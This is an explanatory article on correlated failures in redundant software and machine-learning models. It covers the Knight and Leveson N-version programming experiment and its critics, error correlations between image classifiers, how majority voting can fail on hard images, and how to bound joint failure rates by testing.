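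Programs that contain the same mistake can fail on different tests. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds the numbers. This mistake caused between 71 and 206 failures in each program, but made two or more fail together on only eight tests. In another case, students forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. As a result, one of their programs failed on 231 tests and another on 37, and all 37 were among the 231.

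### The dispute over the experiment

The result angered some supporters of N-version programming, notably Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. In 1990, Knight and Leveson quoted the critics' objections and answered each one in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Avizienis and his colleagues argued that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise, with too little testing and no proper development method. They said a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than those in earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to UCLA's, whose results were also inconsistent with independent failures. Voting again helped a great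 deal despite this. A single program failed on 0.6% of inputs on average, while a majority vote of three programs failed on 0.02%.

The critics also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs, in which only one pair of the 82 faults found before acceptance was identical. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because programs with different faults can also fail together. Many joint failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment came from faults that looked unrelated, sometimes in different parts of the programs. According to Knight and Leveson, the published UCLA papers contain no test of whether the programs failed independently.

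Another disagreement was about what counts as failure. Joseph argued that a vote gives a wrong result only if a majority makes the same error, and that Knight and Leveson should not have counted cases where a majority failed in different ways. Knight and Leveson answered that a system has failed if it gives no correct output when one is needed. Each position makes sense for some systems. Disagreement is fairly safe for a railway signal, which can turn red when its programs disagree, but an aircraft's flight controls may need a correct answer immediately.

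The two sides also disagreed about which experiment had allowed more diversity. Avizienis considered the missile problem too small because its specification was only six pages long. Knight and Leveson replied that their specification was short because it let the students choose their methods, whereas UCLA's 64 pages prescribed many of the algorithms. If so, UCLA's development process was narrower, which in Eckhardt and Lee's terms would tend to make difficulty vary more.

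Knight and Leveson make a stronger case than their critics, who offered no measurements to support the assumption that versions fail independently. They tested one small program written by students, and concluded only that the reliability of N-version programming "may not be as high as theory predicts" under independence. Their result doesn't show that the method is useless, and they never said it did. They also note that hardly anyone had compared it with other uses of the same money, such as more thorough testing.

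Interest in the method has revived because language models can now write many versions of a program cheaply, as The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) describes. But versions written by one language model come from a single development process, so Eckhardt and Lee's result applies to them directly.

### Error correlations between image models

In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (February 2025), Li, Sarna and Lin tested what happens when models share training data or a pretrained part. Two of them were researchers at the reinsurer Munich Re and the third was at the engineering insurer Hartford Steam Boiler. Insurers have an interest in joint failure because it could bring many claims at once.

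In the first test, seven image classifiers were trained on the same 2,000 photographs from CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, and tested on 500 others. Errors correlated strongly between two convolutional networks, between two simpler neural networks, and between a random forest and XGBoost, which both combine many decision trees. The convolutional networks' errors correlated only weakly with those of the other models.

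The choice of algorithm therefore mattered a lot, even with identical training data. This can be consistent with the finding that very different ImageNet networks fail on the same pictures, because a decision tree differs from a convolutional network much more than one deep network differs from another. Li and colleagues kept the training sets small and didn't try to make the models accurate, partly so that there would be more errors to compare. Better training might remove many of the errors that the models didn't share. The correlations are also imprecise, because there were only 500 test pictures.

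The results give some support to Littlewood and Miller's idea that different methods can reduce joint failure. They don't show that a company should add a random forest to a good vision system, since the forest may be too inaccurate to catch many of the system's errors. To decide that, the company would need to know the joint failure rate of models that people would use in practice.

For the test of shared parts, the team took eight pretrained networks and added a small trainable layer to each for four separate tasks: recognising everyday objects, types of land in satellite images, handwritten digits and items of clothing. A network that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Versions built on VGG networks, for example, made fewer errors on all four tasks than those built on ResNets.

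Li and colleagues conclude that errors in a pretrained model propagate to the products built on it, but their measurements support only a weaker claim. The four tasks use different pictures, so models for different tasks cannot fail on the same picture, and the correlations compare overall error rates instead. These correlations suggest that a poor choice of pretrained network can make several products worse at once, which matters to an insurer with many customers. They do not measure how often a second model would catch the first one's mistakes.

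### Higher accuracy, same hard images

Combining models can raise average accuracy while making the results on the hardest images worse. Suppose that a test set has three kinds of image:

| Images | Share | One model wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of very many wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 30% | 30% | 21.6% | 0% |
| Hard | 10% | 90% | 97.2% | 100% |
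| All | 100% | 18% | 16.2% | 10% |

With enough models voting, accuracy rises from 82% to 90%, which would look like a clear success on a benchmark. All of the improvement comes from the moderate images. On the hard images, accuracy falls from 10% for a single model to zero for the large vote. If the hard images show pedestrians at night, the vote is more dangerous than a single model despite its higher overall accuracy.

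Voting also can't help with photographs that every model gets wrong, such as the 14.3% that all 13 of Meding and colleagues' ResNet-18 variants misclassified. Some of those photographs have faulty labels, but anyone arguing that a system is safe has to account for the rest.

The joint failure rate also depends on how common hard images are. In the earlier example, suppose that driving at night raises the share of hard images from 10% to 30%. The rate at which both models fail nearly triples, from 6.8% to 20.2%, but kappa rises only from 0.64 to 0.70. An engineer who relied on daytime measurements would estimate nighttime kappa fairly well but badly underestimate how often both models fail at night.

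Littlewood and colleagues conclude that multiplying two failure rates of one in a thousand does not justify claiming a joint failure rate of one in a million. The pair itself has to be tested on inputs that represent actual use. If two models never fail together on *n* independently chosen images, one can be 95% confident that their joint failure rate is below about 3/*n*. A test with no joint failures on 50,000 photographs, the size of ImageNet's validation set, would support a claim of at most about one joint failure in 17,000 images. Supporting a claim of one in a million would take about three million images. Long video recordings provide fewer independent tests than they have frames, because neighbouring frames show almost the same scene.
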